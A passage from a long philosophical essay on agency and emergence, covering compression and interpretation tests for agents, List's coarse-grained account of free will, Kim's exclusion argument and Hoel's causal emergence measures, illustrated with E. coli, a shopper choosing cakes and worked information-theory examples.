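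*E. coli* probably belongs near the thermostat. "Keep going if the sugar has risen, and otherwise tumble more" is about as short as "it wants sugar". To cover D-fucose as well, we have to add to the first description that the compound binds to the same protein, and to the second that the bacterium has a false belief. A neuron that fires when its inputs pass a threshold can also be described briefly as a device. If its firing were very hard to describe as a reaction but easy to describe as serving a goal, the test would support calling it an agent.

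The test also has a limit on how strongly it can favour agents. If the devices include every rule that a computer could follow, one of them is a program that plans how to achieve a goal. Describing an agent as a device then adds at most the length of that program to the description, however long anyone watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest penalising devices for computing time, which loosens the limit. But the limit also reflects the fact that an agent is a kind of device.

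*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) drops the comparison with a rival and scores behaviour by how well a goal-seeking model predicts it. Following the principle of maximum entropy, the model makes the behaviour as random as a given level of success at the goal allows. For a single decision, this gives the same rule that let a bent coin count as choosing how it lands, so the goal needs independent support.

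### Can one read beliefs off a known mechanism?

Comparing predictions matters most to an observer who doesn't know the mechanism. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) instead assumes that the observer knows exactly how a system's internal state responds to inputs. It then looks for an interpretation map, which assigns each internal state a belief, represented as a probability distribution over something hidden. The map is consistent if every input moves the system to a state whose assigned belief is what Bayes' rule requires.

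Virgo and colleagues give the example of a counter that stores how many more inputs of one kind than of another have arrived. Suppose it counts how many more times a receptor has been bound than unbound, and call this number k. If the receptor is bound with probability 0.8 in rich medium and 0.2 in poor medium, we can interpret k as the belief that the odds of rich medium are 4ᵏ to 1. Each bound signal adds one to k and multiplies the odds by four, as Bayes' rule requires. But probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 work just as well, with odds of 1.5ᵏ to 1. When k is 2, the counter's confidence in rich medium is 94 per cent on the first interpretation and 69 per cent on the second, and nothing in its workings favours either. They accept this, but leave open whether a wider context, such as the counter's evolutionary history, could decide between the interpretations.

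The approach allows for mistakes, which the rule for deriving temperature from molecules did not. An interpretation's model of the world need not match the real world, so a system can update its beliefs perfectly and still be wrong. For example, one can say that a bacterium surrounded by D-fucose has a false belief about food. The original free energy argument instead derives the model from the system's actual surroundings.

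It also excludes many systems. A machine with finitely many states can have a non-trivial interpretation only if some changes of state are impossible for a given input. A protein noisy enough to jump from any state to any other, whatever the input, could therefore be interpreted only as having trivial beliefs. This result applies to exact updating, and an approximate version might not exclude the protein.

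Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, add goals. A POMDP is a standard mathematical problem in which someone must act well without seeing the full state of the world. A system counts as solving a POMDP if it has a consistent interpretation and always takes the best action given its beliefs and goal. Many physical states can correspond to the same belief, so the interpretation is also a coarse-graining. Biehl and Virgo apply the word "agent" to the system together with its interpretation. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) instead interprets only a system's externally visible behaviour.

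Consistency is still too easy to achieve in one respect. If every outcome is equally good, every action is the best one, so any system can have that goal. Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, find something similar for beliefs. They start from an old claim that whatever successfully regulates a system must be a model of it. They prove that once an observer has chosen which conditions count as good, such as a room temperature between 19 and 25 degrees, the observer can interpret anything that maintains those conditions as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. These beliefs may be trivial. If the room never leaves that temperature range, even a brick in it can be interpreted as having a belief, but only that the temperature is within the range.

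These results undermine the idea that agency disappears once we understand the mechanism, since they use full knowledge of the mechanism to find the beliefs. They help less in deciding which beliefs a system really has. Millhouse suggests limiting the length of the interpreting program, which would remove the most contrived interpretations but would not show which of the two interpretations of the counter is correct.

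### Relative to what?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that such choices are unavoidable. They start from four conditions: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They say each condition depends on a prior choice. The boundary of a person tapping the ground with a stick might or might not include the stick. Whether a system is the source of an action depends on which causal variables one considers. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal. A fixed rule for responding to inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change. Abel and colleagues call these choices together a reference frame, and conclude that a system is an agent only relative to one.

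Something can be relative to a frame and still be real. A train's speed depends on whether one measures it from the platform or from another train, but physicists can convert one measurement into the other. Abel and colleagues offer no such conversion, and they say that a precise definition of frames, a formal proof and a principle for choosing between frames are still to come. Some of their choices also look more like choices about what a word means, since two people who disagree about whether a fixed rule is adaptive can agree about everything it does. Boundaries are a better case of frame dependence, because moving a neuron's boundary to include its neighbours changes what counts as its inputs and actions.

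*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that goal-directedness cannot be an objective measure, because it indicates only how well a formal model fits a system. Dennett could accept this reason but still reject the conclusion, because the fit between two things can be an objective fact, as it is with a key and a lock.

### A pattern for whom?

Valentine, who began the LessWrong discussion about agents and materialism, suspected that defining agents as abstractions is circular, because it seems to take an agent to form an abstraction. This isn't a problem for the concept of a hammer, because the person who recognises a hammer isn't part of it, but a definition of "agent" that relies on someone recognising agents would be circular. Dennett seems vulnerable to this objection, since he wrote that patterns have a "loose but unbreakable link to observers".

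His criterion is safer than that remark suggests. Whether some data has a short description is a mathematical question, and the answer doesn't depend on anyone existing to describe it. The length does depend on the language of the description, but translating from one general programming language to another adds at most a fixed number of bits. That could change which model is shorter for a thermostat, where the models differ by a few bits, but is very unlikely to do so for a chess player.

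Other contributors defined agency without referring to an observer. One assumed a world regular enough to allow compression, and defined an agent as a lasting thing in that world that contains a small model of its surroundings and uses free energy to preserve both the model and itself. Another proposed that a system is goal-driven if it would have behaved differently when that was necessary to reach the same goal, and that it has something like preferences if changing one part of it would give it a different goal. Neither definition is circular, but the second includes thermostats, because a thermostat runs the heating longer when someone opens a window, and turning its dial changes its goal.

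Vanessa Kosoy, a researcher on the mathematical theory of agents, argued the opposite, that one can't remove the observer's viewpoint. She argued that before we can say what physics contains, we need an account of which theories to believe, and theories are hypotheses that some agent holds. In her framework, infra-Bayesian physicalism, that agent is basic. Other agents are programs the universe is running that score highly on a mathematical measure, so they emerge from the physical description much as rocks do, but the description remains one agent's belief. She thinks it likely that different agents in the same universe would agree about which programs are running, which would make other agents objective in a sense.

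Dennett made a related point about the Martians. If they theorise, communicate and make bets, they must already see themselves as having beliefs and desires, so they can't lack those concepts. Both points are convincing about inquiry, since nobody can work out what to believe without having a point of view, but they don't show that agency is a basic part of what the inquirer finds. Kosoy's answer therefore gives special status to the inquirer but not to a bacterium or a neuron.

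Another view is that "agent" is a label for a black box, which we use until we know what is inside. This explains why engineers rarely need to say what a thermostat wants. But the chess player on the Game of Life grid isn't a black box, and the broker isn't one to the Martians, yet the intentional stance works for both. Ignorance explains why we need the stance, but not why it works. It works because many different physical details lead to the same result.

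Horibe and Suzuki (2025), in *Agency at the Interface*, suggest another answer, that the pattern can exist for the system itself. They distinguish an observer's coarse-graining from the system's own. *E. coli*'s motors respond to the level of CheY with phosphate attached, whichever molecules carry it, so the cell's own chemistry groups those molecular states together. This is an attractive reply to Valentine because no observer has to choose the grouping. But it can't be enough for agency, since a kitchen scale also responds to the total weight of flour, whichever grains supply it.

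Horibe and Suzuki therefore also require that the coarse variable act back on the parts, and that the system generate its own constraints in a way that no fixed outside model fully captures. On these criteria a bacterium is a minimal agent, while a rolling stone, a steam-engine governor and a language model are not. The last requirement is doubtful, because if it means that observers always fail to model the system completely, it makes agency depend on their ignorance again. Horibe and Suzuki reply that even if a model matched the system perfectly, a difference of origin would remain, because an organism, unlike a designed machine, builds its own organisation. This distinction is clearer, but it concerns where a goal comes from and does not settle whether anything compares ways of reaching it.

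### Levin's test

Michael Levin, who places cells, tissues and animals on a single continuum, thinks that these questions call for experiments and that philosophers can't settle them by definition. He proposes that experimenters find out which kind of model lets them predict and control a system most efficiently, and treat the system as having the degree of agency that the model assumes. To change what a mechanical clock does, one has to alter its parts. A thermostat needs only a new setting, a dog responds to training, and a person may respond to an argument. The further along this series a system is, the less one needs to know about its parts to change its behaviour.

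Control is a useful addition to prediction. We can predict that a lectern will stay where it is by ascribing desires to it, but this gives us no new way to move it. Control also helps with a worry that Rohin Shah raised in a comment on jbkjr's *Grokking the Intentional Stance* (2021) about why an AI system that has so far behaved like an agent should go on doing so in new circumstances. jbkjr replied that the intentional model would have to generalise to those circumstances, which requires further assumptions about how the system works. An experimenter can test some of those assumptions directly by intervening, for example by giving the system false information or blocking its usual route to a goal.

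But the most efficient method of control depends on the tools available. A chemist with a drug that blocks CheY and a child with a lump of sugar would rank models of *E. coli* differently. An anaesthetic controls a person more reliably than an argument does, but that does not make the person any less of an agent. Levin's test works better if one asks whether a kind of control is possible at all, rather than whether it is the most efficient.

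If rewarding a neuron's activity changed how it fired, that would show that the neuron can learn, but not that it compares options.

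## Can the whole have options that its parts do not?

Deciding requires more than one option, and determinism seems to leave only one. If the laws of physics are deterministic, the exact state of the world at one moment allows only one future. Suppose a shopper thinks she can take either of two cakes. If the state of the molecules in and around her already determines that she will take the left one, it is hard to see how the right one was an option.

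Philosophers usually treat this as a problem about free will. A traditional reply is that the shopper can take the right-hand cake as long as she would succeed if she tried. Determinism allows that, because it settles what she will do, not what would have happened if she had tried something else. But an obsession might make her incapable of trying, even though she would succeed if she tried. Christian List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, therefore rejects this reply. He requires that doing otherwise be a real possibility for the agent, and argues that determinism allows this too.

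### Two fine states and one coarse state

Suppose two fine-grained states of a system, a1 and a2, both count as the coarse-grained state A. State a1 always leads to b, which counts as B, and a2 always leads to c, which counts as C.

| Fine history | Coarse history |
|---|---|
| a1, then b | A, then B |
| a2, then c | A, then C |

Each fine state has only one future. But the laws allow one history from coarse state A to B and another from A to C, so at the coarse level both B and C are possible from A.

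List holds that a person's psychological state is like A. Many arrangements of particles are compatible with the same beliefs, desires and surroundings, and some of those arrangements may lead to different actions. He argues that facts about what an agent can do belong to the level at which our best theories describe agents. When we say that Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar, we normally mean that his capacities as an agent allowed it, not that the position of every particle did.

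His general condition concerns whole histories. Take every history that physics allows and replace each fine state in it with the coarse state it belongs to. This gives the set of possible coarse histories. An action is possible for an agent at time t if

at least one possible coarse history matches the actual one up to t and contains the action afterwards.

The match must cover the entire coarse past. Suppose that a1 occurs only after coarse state X, and a2 only after Y. Then X followed by A always leads to B, and Y followed by A always leads to C, so the system never has two possible futures, although A alone is compatible with both. Coarse-graining therefore gives a system more than one possible future only if it hides a difference that has not yet shown at the coarse level but later will. Some groupings hide no such difference. When blue dye spreads through still water, for example, each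 particle's path is very hard to predict, but the density of the dye changes predictably.

Nautilus' *Yes, Determinists, There Is Free Will* (2019), an interview about List's book *Why Free Will Is Real*, sums up his position in its subtitle: "You make choices even if your atoms don't."

### Chance without randomness underneath

Futures described coarsely can also have probabilities. *Emergent Chance* (List and Pivato, 2015) gives the example of a number s between 0 and 1 that changes at each step. It doubles if it is at most one half, and otherwise becomes 2 − 2s. The rule is deterministic, so a start at 1/7 is always followed by 2/7, 4/7, 6/7 and 2/7.

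We can write A whenever s is at most one half and B whenever it is larger. The sequence from 1/7 becomes A, A, B, B, A. Every possible sequence of As and Bs comes from some starting value, and the starting values that produce a given sequence of t letters fill an interval of width 1/2ᵗ. At the coarse level, it is therefore natural to give A and B a chance of one half each at every step, whatever came before, as with a fair coin. A finer grouping doesn't remove the chance, because each step doubles small differences. Someone who knows s to within a thousandth can predict about ten letters and nothing after that.

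List and Pivato also offer a way to tell chance from ignorance at any given level. If learning the complete history at that level up to the present would change a person's probability for an event to 0 or 1, her original probability reflected only her ignorance. Before a gambler throws two dice, the complete coarse history leaves the probability of a double one at 1/36, so this is a chance. Once the dice have landed behind a screen, a person who can't see them will still say 1/36, but the history now includes the result, so her uncertainty is ignorance.

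### Is the extra option only ignorance?

A critic can say that the second future seems possible only because we don't know whether the system is in a1 or a2. If it is in a1, C will not happen.

List replies that higher-level facts are as real as the sciences that rely on them. Beliefs and desires don't appear in physics either, but few people doubt that they exist, because the best explanations of human behaviour need them. Those explanations also assume that people have options. In decision theory, adding or removing an option can change what a person is likely to do even if she would never pick it, and List thinks this is hard to understand unless she could in some sense have picked it. That inference is doubtful, because a cake that another customer has already bought can still affect a shopper's comparison if she doesn't know it has gone.

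The general reply is better. It is an objective fact that A sometimes leads to B and sometimes to C, and an observer could be wrong about it. List and Pivato add that even if people use coarse descriptions only because their minds are limited, the chances at that level are not up to them. But the critic can accept all this, because the objection concerns one system on one occasion. If that system is in a1, it makes no difference that other systems in A go on to C.

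List and Pivato consider it a category mistake to ask for the chance of C given a1, because coarse chances apply only to coarse events. But C corresponds to a set of fine histories, so one can ask the question entirely in fine terms, and the chance is then zero. Fine details also seem to matter to what people can do. Two shoppers might be in the same psychological state, though one has a blood clot that will paralyse her arm before she can reach for a cake. By List's condition both can take the right-hand cake, but only one actually can. In a note, List considers also requiring that the agent succeed if she tries. This deals with the clot, but it brings back part of the analysis he rejected. *Compatibilist Libertarianism* uses a different example, the "atomic slit case", to argue that physical information is relevant to what is possible for an agent.

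Elzein and Pernu (2017), in *Supervenient freedom and the free will deadlock*, explain why a view like List's looked promising. It grants that an agent must be able to do otherwise in her actual circumstances, with the past and the laws of nature held constant. Other philosophers who reconcile free will with determinism often deny that the past or the laws are fixed in the relevant sense, which many of their colleagues consider too large a concession, according to *No Easy Compatibilism*. Elzein and Pernu conclude that the new view has serious problems and doesn't break the deadlock. The two-state example shows the difficulty. C remains open if we hold only the coarse past constant, but people who think that determinism threatens free will hold the entire past constant, including a1, and that rules C out.

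Later critics have made similar points. List had said that one could refute him by showing that physical determinism makes it impossible to do otherwise at the level of agents. Gebharter (2020), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*, derived that result from a simple probabilistic model built on assumptions List is committed to. Peck, in *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism*, argues that List's possibilities remain hypothetical, though List tries to distance himself from that view. Sekatskaya and Gebharter (2024), in *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities*, conclude that List's position is consistent only as a version of classical compatibilism, and that this is not so bad. Gebharter (2025) explores a different repair, modifying the assumption that the fine state fixes the coarse one. This might stop a1 from ruling out C, but it would have a drawback, since the same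 assumption explains how the molecules in air fix its temperature.

Sekatskaya and Gebharter's reading seems the best one. List has identified a real and useful sense of "can", but not the kind of openness that determinism takes away. Whether deciding requires that kind of openness is a separate question.

### What turns an open future into an option?

At the coarse level, a coin about to be tossed has two open futures and a storm may turn north or west, but neither has a choice. List's *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will* can accept this because it also requires the system to be an agent with goals, whose mental states cause what it does. *Architects of Our Own Experience* (Evans, 2024), which builds on the philosopher Jenann Ismael's account of freedom, similarly requires both realisable alternatives and an agent capable of making decisions. These conditions exclude the coin and the storm,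 but they don't explain what makes a system capable of making decisions.

Deciding involves comparing options. This suggests that an open future is an option for a system if something in the system represents that future, and the system would bring it about if it compared well with the alternatives. A coin that could land heads or tails and a storm that could turn north or west have no options in this sense, because nothing in them represents those outcomes.

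This condition doesn't require chance at any level. A shopper might be so reliable that she takes the better cake in every possible history with the same coarse past. By List's condition she can't take the worse one, so she has no choice, although a more erratic shopper would have one. List distinguishes what is possible for an agent from what is rational. On his reading, when Martin Luther said he could do no other, he could have renounced his criticism of the Church, but only reaffirming it fitted his convictions. This reading works only if there is a possible history in which someone with exactly Luther's psychological past renounces the criticism. List accepts that there would be no free will in his sense if psychology were deterministic.

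Deciding seems compatible with determinism. The chess player on the Game of Life grid is fully deterministic and might make the same move every time it faced the same position, but it would still make that move because it rated that move above the others. The other legal moves are options because it would have played any one of them if it had rated that one highest.

This is close to the traditional reply about trying, so it has to account for obsession. An obsessive shopper may know about the second cake, but nothing she could learn about the cakes would change what she does. We can therefore require that some realistic change in the system's information would reverse its choice. With that addition, a person can have options in a deterministic world even if none of her molecules has any.

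### A bacterium and one of its molecules

*E. coli* has open futures in List's sense, because it tumbles at partly random moments and a running cell can usually either keep running or tumble. Unlike the odds of a coin toss, the chance of a tumble also depends on information. Suppose that runs last one second on average when the sugar concentration is steady and two seconds when it is rising, and that tumbles start at random. The chance of a tumble within the next tenth of a second is then 9.5 per cent when the concentration is steady and 4.9 per cent when it is rising.

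But the cell compares sugar levels. It does not compare running with tumbling, and no known part of it represents where either would lead. So although both are open futures, and information affects which one happens, they are not options for the cell in the sense just described.

A single molecule of CheY, the protein that carries the signal to the motors, has open futures too. List and Pivato point out that a dye particle under a microscope seems to wander at random, even if the collisions that move it are deterministic. CheY drifts through the cell similarly. If we describe it without the surrounding water molecules, it may reach one motor, another or none. Open futures therefore don't distinguish wholes from parts, because they can appear at any size when a description leaves out details that will soon make a difference. The molecule's chances also depend on the sugar outside, which affects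 whether it carries a phosphate. But CheY retains no trace of earlier sugar levels, so it can't make even the cell's comparison between present and past levels.

### Does the whole need randomness in its parts?

Potter, Ellis and Mitchell (2025), in *Reframing the Free Will Debate*, deny that the fine description leaves only one future. They argue that modern physics provides no good evidence for determinism at any scale. Quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for what will happen when particles interact. Heisenberg's uncertainty principle also implies that a particle never has an exact position and an exact momentum at once. On their reading, the world has no precise present state from which a single future could follow.

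Many philosophers accept this for particles but think that the randomness disappears in anything as large as a neuron. Potter and colleagues call the arguments for this "Las Vegas arguments", because they are meant to show that what happens in the quantum realm stays there. One such argument appeals to decoherence, in which contact with the environment removes quantum interference. Potter and colleagues reply that decoherence explains why nobody sees a cat that is both alive and dead, but that it is still random which outcome occurs. They conclude that many futures are always open, and that the important question is where control comes from, since an agent has to prevent all the other physically possible outcomes to do what it wants. On this view, the whole selects among outcomes that indeterminacy in its parts makes possible.

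Their case against determinism is less conclusive than they suggest. They cite Bell's theorem against the idea that hidden variables determine quantum outcomes, but the theorem excludes only local hidden variables. Louis de Broglie and David Bohm's version of quantum mechanics is deterministic, and it is consistent with the theorem because it allows influences at a distance. List's argument has the advantage of not depending on how this dispute is resolved.

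Ellis had earlier debated the question with the physicist Carlo Rovelli in *Physics, Determinism, and the Brain* (2020). Rovelli held that the initial state of the particles fixes the probabilities of everything that follows. If people on two planets play chess by different rules, he argued, their memories must differ, and so must the connections between their neurons. Ellis replied that the brain is an open system, and that new information keeps arriving and changing those connections, so its initial physical state can't determine what it does later. This is true of the brain alone, but Rovelli's claim also covers the surroundings that influence the brain, so new information arriving from them doesn't refute his claim.

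Even if the parts are truly random, the whole may not need that randomness to select anything. A chess program can use a deterministic formula to produce a scattered list of moves and then compare them. If a radioactive source replaced the formula, the program might compare different moves, but it would choose among them in the same way. Randomness after the comparison would reduce the program's control, because it would sometimes rate one move highest and play another. *Developing a Naturalistic Metaphysics for Biological Agency* (Potter, 2025) addresses this worry with a model of deliberation in which several actions are physically open and the agent has enough control over which one it takes. If that model is right, the control comes from the deliberation, which could work equally well on options produced by a deterministic formula.

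Randomness doesn't make something a chooser. A radioactive atom may or may not decay in the next minute, and if quantum randomness is real, no finer description would rule out either outcome, yet the atom has no options. A neuron's noisy ion channels may likewise give it several physically possible futures, whether or not anything inside it compares them.

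## Can the whole cause what its parts do not?

A shopper decides on the left one of two cakes, and her arm moves towards it. A physiologist with perfect instruments could trace the movement back from her muscles through her nerves to her brain without finding a step that needed the decision as an extra cause. If the nerve impulses were enough to move her arm, it is unclear what her decision contributed. The philosopher Jaegwon Kim developed this worry into what is now called the exclusion argument.

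### Kim's exclusion argument

Applied to the shopper, the argument runs as follows:

1. The activity of her neurons is a sufficient cause of her arm's movement.
2. Her decision depends on that activity but isn't identical to it, since a slightly different pattern of activity could have amounted to the same decision.
3. An event with one sufficient cause has no other cause at the same time, unless two independent causes happen to coincide, as when two assassins shoot the same victim at once.
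4. Her decision and her neural activity are not independent causes that happen to coincide.
5. So her decision does not cause her arm to move.

Kim thought the best way to keep the decision as a cause was to deny step 2. If the decision simply is the neural activity, it causes whatever that activity causes, but nothing that a description of the neurons would leave out.

The argument may prove too much. Neural activity depends on the movements of ions, so similar steps seem to show that neurons cause nothing either. The philosopher Ned Block asked whether all causal power would then "drain away" to the lowest level of physics, or vanish if there is no lowest level. Kim replied that large objects have causal powers that their parts lack. A ten-kilogram table can do things that none of its particles can, because none of them has that mass.

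This reply gives the whole an uncontroversial way to cause what no single part causes. It also shows that the exclusion argument compares two descriptions of the same whole, rather than a whole with its parts. One description refers to a decision and the other to billions of neurons acting together, and according to the argument only the finer one names the cause.

### Which state makes the difference?

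Stephen Yablo (1992) imagined a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red. Someone shows it a scarlet triangle, and it pecks. The triangle's scarlet colour was sufficient for the peck, but the pigeon would also have pecked at a crimson one. Yablo concluded that redness is the better candidate for the cause, because a cause should include no more detail than the effect requires.

James Woodward's interventionist theory of causation supports a similar conclusion. Roughly, one thing causes another if an experimenter could change the second by changing the first. Christian List and Peter Menzies (2009) used a related idea to reply to Kim. They proposed that a cause is a difference-maker, which means that the effect occurs if the cause is present and doesn't occur if the cause is absent. The shopper's preference and her exact neural state compare as follows:

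| Candidate cause | If it is present | If it is absent |
|---|---|---|
| Preference for the left cake | she takes the left cake | she takes the right cake |
| Exact pattern of neural activity | she takes the left cake | a slightly different pattern gives her the same preference, and she still takes the left cake |

The preference passes both tests, but the exact pattern fails the second. In cases like this, the coarse state excludes the fine one as the cause, which reverses Kim's conclusion. List and Menzies pointed out that this depends on the facts. If a tiny change in her neurons would have made her reach for the other cake without changing her preference, the preference would not be the difference-maker.

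The answer also depends on which effect we want to explain. Her preference explains why she took the left cake, but the exact timing of her nerve impulses explains why her hand followed one path rather than another a millimetre higher.

A supporter of Kim can object that this changes the subject. On their view, a real cause produces its effect, as a nerve impulse makes a muscle contract, and facts about what would have happened otherwise only help to explain the effect. That may be a fair point about causation in general. But to find out whether the shopper decided, we need to know what she would have done if the options had compared differently, which is a question about difference-making.

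But difference-makers are very common. In *E. coli*, for example, the amount of CheY with phosphate attached makes the difference to how often the cell tumbles, regardless of which CheY molecules carry the phosphate. The reply to Kim therefore preserves a causal role for decisions, but also for many other coarse-grained properties.

### Effective information

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel has tried to measure how much causal work each level of description does. He introduced the theory of causal emergence with Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi in 2013, and developed it in *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory* (2017). The theory uses effective information, a measure, in bits, of how much a system's present state fixes its next state when the present state is set at random. Written with H for entropy, the number of bits of uncertainty, it is

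effective information = H(next state) − average H(next state, given the present state),

where an imagined experimenter puts the system into each of its possible states equally often. Randomising in this way has the same purpose as in a medical trial. How often people happen to use a light switch doesn't affect how strongly the switch controls the bulb, so the measure ignores it.

One of Hoel's examples is a system with four states. From state 1, 2 or 3, it moves to one of those three states, each with a probability of one third. From state 4, it never leaves. A ball on a shaking tray would behave like this if the tray had a wide hollow, where the ball could roll between three positions, and a narrow one that held it still.

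If the experimenter sets each state a quarter of the time, the next state is also equally likely to be any of the four, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Learning that the present state is 4 removes all of it. Learning that the present state is 1, 2 or 3 leaves three equally likely possibilities, or log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. The average uncertainty that remains is therefore 0.75 × 1.585 = 1.19 bits, and

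effective information = 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

We can merge states 1, 2 and 3 into a coarse state A and call state 4 B. Each coarse state is always followed by itself. If the experimenter sets A and B equally often, there is 1 bit of uncertainty about the next state, and learning the present state removes all of it, so the effective information is 1 bit. Hoel calls such an increase over the four-state description causal emergence.

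Hoel compares the system to a noisy telephone line to explain how throwing away detail could add information. A sender sets the state and a receiver reads the next one. The sender tries to transmit two bits per step with four signals, but the system scrambles signals 1, 2 and 3. With only A and B, the sender transmits one bit per step and the receiver always gets it right. The coarse description works like an error-correcting code, which makes a message reliable by treating many slightly different signals as the same.

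Causal emergence can occur without noise. If states 1, 2 and 3 all led to state 1 with certainty, the fine description would still have 0.81 bits and the coarse one 1 bit, because several causes would share one effect. Noise isn't enough to produce causal emergence either, since a noisy system has none if every state is equally unpredictable and all states are equally easy to reach. Causal emergence is also impossible if every state leads to exactly one state and no two states lead to the same one. Classical mechanics describes an isolated system this way, since its laws can be run backwards as well as forwards.

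Hoel answers that whether fundamental physics has this form is an open question, and that the systems scientists study are never isolated. This justifies using the measure in biology but weakens the measure as a reply to Kim, whose argument concerns the complete physical state. If a full description of the shopper and her surroundings left nothing uncertain about what came before or after, no coarser description could have more effective information. Hoel's later paper, *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025), adds that a model of the entire universe would contain no causation, because nobody could intervene on it from outside. That is a reason to doubt Kim's first step, but it comes from the interventionist view of causation, not from any measurement in bits.

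### Romeo and his atoms

Hoel applied the theory to agents in *Agent Above, Atom Below*. He argued that agents, with their intentions and goals, can causally emerge from their underlying physics, and that an atom-by-atom description of an agent is a poor causal model. He told Quanta Magazine, in *A Theory of Reality as More Than the Sum of Its Parts* (2017), that causal emergence is a way of claiming that "your agent description is really real".

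In the essay's thought experiment, Romeo's brain might have only a sparse network of causes and effects when taken out of its surroundings. Once Romeo can move about, his brain's outputs change what he sees, which changes his brain's later states. Some of the causal paths from one brain state to another therefore run through the outside world, and nobody could find them by examining the brain alone. Hoel suggests that these paths make Romeo's behaviour look purposeful.

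This is a sensible warning against looking for the whole of a decision inside the skull, but it doesn't separate Romeo from simpler things such as a thermostat, whose output also returns to it through the room. To show that Romeo's decisions have causal power in Hoel's sense, someone would have to measure effective information for his atoms and for his psychological states. The essay instead argues by analogy with much smaller systems.

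### The same probabilities for both descriptions

The result for four states depends on how the experimenter sets them. For the coarse description, the experimenter puts the system into A half the time and B half the time. Because A consists of three fine states, this means setting states 1, 2 and 3 with a probability of 1/6 each and state 4 with a probability of 1/2. Under those probabilities, there are 1.79 bits of uncertainty about the next fine state. Knowing the present state removes all of that uncertainty if the state is 4, and leaves 1.585 bits if it is 1, 2 or 3. Each case occurs half the time, so an average of 0.79 bits remains, and the fine description also carries 1.79 − 0.79 = 1 bit.

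One can also recalculate the coarse result using the original probabilities. If the four fine states are equally likely, A has a probability of 3/4 and B has a probability of 1/4, so the coarse description carries only 0.81 bits.

| How the experimenter sets the system | Fine description | Coarse description |
|---|---|---|
| Four fine states equally often | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| Two coarse states equally often | 1 bit | 1 bit |

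The two descriptions have the same value in each row. Hoel's result comes from comparing the fine description in the upper row with the coarse one in the lower row.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this objection in a 2017 blog post, *Higher-level causation exists (but I wish it didn't)*, where he called the result "a normalization issue". He pointed out that if the probabilities match, a fine description must always be at least as informative as a coarse one, because anybody who knows the fine state can work out the coarse state. Aaronson still accepts that coarse causes exist, such as the itch that made him scratch his nose, and thinks that every reductionist accepts them too.

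Hoel replied in *A primer on causal emergence* that matching the probabilities leads to absurd results. To measure how strongly a light switch controls a bulb, one would have to know how many arrangements of atoms count as "up" and how many as "down". Nobody investigates switches like that, and the counts would have nothing to do with the switch's effect on the bulb. He also thinks an experimenter who uses the coarse probabilities on the fine states is no longer really studying the fine description.

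Hoel is right that a measure of the switch's influence shouldn't depend on counting atoms. Setting "up" and "down" equally often is a good way to study a switch, and setting fine-grained states equally often may be a good way to study atoms. But subtracting one result from the other doesn't necessarily reveal extra causation in the system. A survey that counts every household once will find a smaller average household than a survey that asks every person how many people are in their household, because large households contain more people to ask. Both averages are useful, and the gap between them comes from the different ways of counting.

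Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, add that the equal probabilities come from outside the system under study. They also object that interventions on Hoel's coarse states can be ambiguous, because Hoel allows mergers of states that behave differently and averages over them. Raising a patient's total cholesterol is ambiguous in the same way, since the effect on the heart depends on which kind of cholesterol goes up. The ball example avoids this problem because its merged states all behave alike, so it doesn't matter which of them the experimenter uses to bring about A. Eberhardt and Lee also show that leaving out a variable and then grouping states can give a different result from grouping the states first.

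In the preprint *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns* (2020), the philosopher Joe Dewhurst argues that even if the measure is sound, Hoel has shown how a coarse description can be more useful for prediction and control, but this doesn't amount to a new causal power. Nobody can change the shopper's preference without also changing her neurons, so we can't test the preference's effects separately. Dewhurst suggests treating Hoel's coarse states as real patterns in Dennett's sense. He also discusses the topic in *Causal emergence from effective information* (2021).

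This seems right about powers, but it doesn't affect the difference-making reply to Kim, which doesn't assume that the preference adds causal power to that of the neurons. Dewhurst also notes that List and Pivato argued for something like the opposite of Hoel's result, because their coarse-graining turns a deterministic system into a chancy one. Different groupings can have either effect, but the contrast is awkward for anyone who uses both results to defend agency. A coarse description that is as reliable as possible leaves only one future open from each state, so an agent described that way would have no options in List's sense.

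### What the 2025 version changes

In *Now published*, an essay announcing *Causal Emergence 2.0*, Hoel acknowledged that the original theory had flaws and that its measure of causation had left some people unconvinced. The new version starts from two simpler ideas. A cause is sufficient to the extent that the effect follows it, and necessary to the extent that the effect would not occur without it. Hoel averages these over a whole system, or uses two related quantities. Determinism is high when each state reliably leads to one next state, and specificity is high when different states lead to different next states. The score for a description is

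determinism + specificity − 1,

which equals the information that the present state carries about the next, divided by the most that a system with that many states could carry.

For the ball on the tray, the fine description carries 0.81 of a possible 2 bits and scores 0.41, while the coarse one carries 1 of a possible 1 bit and scores 1. With matched probabilities, where the coarse states are equally likely, the fine description scores 0.5 and the coarse one 1. The coarse description still scores higher, so Aaronson's objection does not defeat the new measure in this case. Hoel still recommends equal probabilities at each scale but no longer needs them to detect emergence.

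The result now means something different, though. Take a system of eight states in two groups of four, in which every state moves at random within its own group. The fine description and the two-state description each carry 1 bit, so there is no emergence under the original theory. Under the new one, the fine description scores 1/3 and the coarse one scores 1. The coarse states carry the same information about the future as the fine states, but leave out the distinctions that make no difference to it. That is a good reason to use them, and much the same reason that Yablo had for preferring "red" to "scarlet", but it is harder to see as causal power that the fine states lack.

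The new version also no longer picks out a single scale. The original theory chose the scale with the most effective information, which could mean that the fine states had no causal role. Hoel now starts from the finest description, merges states step by step, and credits each step with any increase in the score. Some systems are "top-heavy", meaning that the coarsest useful description contributes most of the gain, while others have gains spread over many intermediate scales. In *Now published*, he suggests that free will requires a person to be top-heavy, with psychological states contributing more than cells or molecules. Scientists could in principle test whether people are top-heavy, but a positive result would fall well short of establishing free will, because the ball's tray is top-heavy too.

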